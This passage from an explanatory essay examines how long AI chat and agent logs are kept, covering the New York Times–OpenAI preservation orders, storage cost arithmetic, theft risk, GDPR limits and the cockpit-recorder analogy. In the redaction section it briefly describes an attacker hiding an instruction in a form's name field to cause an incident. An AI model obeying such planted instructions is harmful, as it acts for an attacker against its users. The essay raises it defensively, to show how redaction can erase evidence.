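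District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. The inference is reasonable, but people also delete chats about their health, work and families. A large random sample of the deleted chats would have let the publishers estimate how common infringement was without requiring OpenAI to keep the rest.

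OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, still required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

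The parties also disputed how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this offer, and that in January 2026 Stein upheld her decision and dismissed the objection that it would invade users' privacy. OpenAI says it complied after removing or masking personal details and restricted what the Times could copy or print.

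In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. In the order, quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Wang told the two sides to agree on how to remove users' identities from these logs too.

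On 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them, and that it misrepresented how easily it could search its data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they filed the request after questioning an OpenAI employee under oath. These are one side's allegations, and most of that testimony is not public.

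A company could conclude from this case that it should stop deleting relevant logs as soon as it expects a lawsuit, because in US federal courts Rule 37(e) allows penalties for losing electronic evidence that a party should have preserved. It could also conclude that it should store less in the first place, since the order did not affect data that OpenAI had never kept. Rule 37(e) does not penalize failing to create a log, so storing less is safer for the company unless it has a separate duty to record.

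### What storage costs

Storage is a weak reason to keep less text. A token averages about four characters, so a run of one million tokens produces about 4 MB of text. A company that logs 100,000 such runs a day and keeps them for 180 days stores 18 million runs, or about 72 TB.

The amount rises quickly if the company stores the model's whole input at every call, because each input repeats the conversation so far. Suppose a run has 200 calls, and each adds 5,000 tokens. The last input contains a million tokens, but the 200 inputs together contain:

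5,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 200) = 100.5 million tokens

That is about 402 MB instead of 4 MB, and nearly all of it is repetition. The company can avoid this by storing each passage once under its hash and recording each call's input as a list of hashes. With 32-byte hashes, the lists for all 200 calls add about 0.6 MB. An investigator can still reconstruct exactly what the model received in any call.

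The attention cache takes up far more space. While a model works, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has read, so that it does not have to recalculate them. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, each token requires:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The first 2 stands for the key and the value. A run of a million tokens needs about 328 GB. The table compares the costs for all 18 million runs, assuming $23 per terabyte per month, Amazon's long-standing US list price for standard storage. It also includes fingerprints like those TOPLOC saves to check which model ran.

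| What the company keeps | Per run | 18 million runs | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, each passage once | 4 MB | 72 TB | $1,700 |
| The same, with lists of hashes | 4.6 MB | 84 TB | $1,900 |
| Model fingerprints | 8 MB | 145 TB | $3,300 |
| The whole input at every call | 402 MB | 7,236 TB | $166,000 |
| Attention cache | 328 GB | 5.9 million TB | $136 million |

If the model costs $1 per million tokens, the runs cost $3 million a month, so storing the text adds less than 0.1 percent. Amazon has charged as little as about $1 per terabyte for archive storage, where retrieving files can take hours.

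There is little reason to store the attention cache, because investigators can recalculate it, with small rounding differences, by running the saved text through the same model. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model of this shape take up about 140 GB, less than half the cache of one run, so keeping a copy of every retired model is a much better use of storage.

Recording also slows systems down very little. At the Agent Flight Recorder's median speed, a run with 1,000 events would take about a twentieth of a second longer. Making a model's answers exactly repeatable slows it down far more, adding about 60 percent to the running time in Thinking Machines' test.

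Reading the records is the larger expense. The analysis by Wijk and colleagues cost roughly $300 in computing credits per transcript. Those transcripts were unusually long, but at that rate, reading 100,000 runs a day would cost $30 million. Anthropic used a cheaper method, a two-stage search in which simple scanning removed 98 percent of the transcripts before Claude read any of them.

### Logs as a target for thieves

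The expected harm to the people described in the logs may far exceed the cost of storage. Suppose the 18 million runs are customers' conversations, thieves have a 1 percent chance of stealing them each year, and a theft does $10 of harm per conversation. The expected harm is $1.8 million a year, while storing the text costs about $20,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why storage cost alone should not determine how long to keep private conversations. Halving the retention period would halve the number of conversations at risk.

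Even organisations that work with sensitive records every day can expose them. In May 2026, METR left a database query tool exposed on the public website where readers view its transcripts, and a bug in the tool allowed outsiders to read unpublished evaluation data. METR had intended the database to hold only data from less sensitive models, but some records from sensitive models were also stored there. When METR learned that attackers were targeting it, it took the tool offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug. METR has since begun to log more of its database queries, which can help establish what an intruder read.

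Logs of agents can be especially useful to thieves because they may contain passwords and access keys as well as private text. A scaffold should remove passwords and keys before it writes an entry. It can instead record an identifier for each credential the agent used, so that investigators can see which one it was but a thief can't use the entry to log in.

### Minimisation and erasure under the GDPR

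Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and may not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. As datenschutz-notizen points out, "necessary" is hard to quantify. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems gives companies a clear justification for keeping logs at least that long, but not for keeping every detail in them.

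People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company can refuse in some cases, including when it must keep the data by law or needs it for legal claims. If client 7731 asks the advisory firm to erase everything, the firm can refuse to erase the Product Q order, which financial law requires it to keep. The firm would find it harder to justify keeping a conversation in which the client discussed a divorce and bought nothing.

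Privacy rules can slow investigations, as they did when Anthropic was looking for its server bugs in 2025. That is a reason to plan emergency access to users' conversations, with a named approver and a log of what each engineer read, but not to let engineers read them at any time.

### Ways to keep less

Companies can reduce the risk without deleting everything at once. Each of these methods removes or protects something different.

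| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered retention | The company keeps brief records of actions for years and full text for months | A late investigation may need the text |
| Redaction | Software removes names, account numbers and other personal details | It can miss identifying details or remove one that mattered |
| Destroying keys | The company encrypts records and later deletes the key | One surviving copy of the key makes the records readable |
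| Legal hold | The company suspends deletion of records that a case may need | A broad hold cancels the other protections |

Tiered retention is most useful for agents because records of their actions are small. Suppose each of the 200 calls in a run produces two 512-byte events, one for the request and one for the result. At 100,000 runs a day, keeping these events for five years takes about 37 TB, roughly half the storage needed to keep the full text for 180 days. The company could also keep the full text of a random 1 percent of runs for five years, which adds about 7 TB. Investigators could use this sample to find out when a widespread fault began, but any particular run would have only a 1 percent chance of being included.

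Redaction works best for details in predictable formats, such as card numbers. It is less reliable for conversations, because a person who mentions a rare illness and a small home town may be identifiable without a name. Redaction can also destroy evidence. If an attacker causes an incident by hiding an instruction in the "name" field of a form, software that replaces every name in the log with "[NAME]" deletes that instruction.

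Backups are hard to search for one client's records. If the firm encrypts each client's records with a separate key, it can make all the copies unreadable by destroying every copy of that key. The hash chain remains intact if the firm computed the hashes from the encrypted records. Hashes of the original text would be riskier, since someone could guess a short entry such as "client consent: no" and check whether its hash matches. The firm could also destroy a key to hide evidence, so an outside witness should receive a record of each deletion and the reason for it.

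A legal hold has to begin before the deletion date, because nobody can recover a key after its last copy is gone. It should also be specific. After the order for Product Q, the firm needs to preserve the assistant's conversations about that product, the retrieval store and the versions in use, but not every client's chats. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by the law firm Duane Morris, describes the ChatGPT orders as both a warning of how far preservation demands can reach and an opportunity for companies to propose narrower, privacy-conscious methods.

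These methods show where mandatory logging is worthwhile. The case is strong for test transcripts and for records of payments, deletions and other outside actions, because these records are cheap and usually less revealing than conversations. A duty to keep the full text of every consumer conversation for years is much harder to defend, because few of them will matter to an investigation, while all of them could leak or end up in a lawsuit.

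### From two hours to 25 in the cockpit

Aviation has had to decide how much to record people at work. A cockpit voice recorder captures the crew's conversation and other sounds, overwriting the oldest part as it goes. For years, airliners in the United States had to keep only the last two hours. That was usually enough after a crash, because the recorder stopped with the aircraft, but it was too short when an aircraft kept flying after a dangerous event.

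In July 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four other airliners were waiting. The jet flew again the next day, and its cockpit voice recorder overwrote the crew's conversation before investigators could secure it. In 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended recorders that keep 25 hours of audio. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and investigators again lost the recording because nobody had stopped the recorder in time. In May 2024, Congress required 25-hour recorders in new airliners and, within six years, in existing ones.

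The reasoning behind the change also applies to AI agents, which can keep running after they cause harm. A retention period should be longer than people need to notice an incident and stop the deletion. That may take a day after a near miss in the air. Anthropic took more than six months to find its January incident, so a developer should keep test transcripts for at least a year.

Longer recordings also worried pilots, who did not want employers or the public to hear their conversations. US law forbids the Safety Board from publishing the recordings, although it can release transcripts of the relevant parts. In lawsuits, a party can normally obtain a recording only if a judge reviews it in private and finds that a fair trial requires it. No comparable statute protected ChatGPT users' logs, so the court and the parties had to work out protections during the case.

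Legislators could give AI incident logs similar protection in exchange for longer retention. Companies would then have less reason to avoid recording, and users could be more certain about who could read their conversations. But injured people might lose evidence they need, such as the text that led an agent to order the wrong dose of heart medicine. An exception for fair trials, like the one for cockpit recordings, would reduce that risk, though a judge would need technical help to find the relevant part of a million-token transcript.
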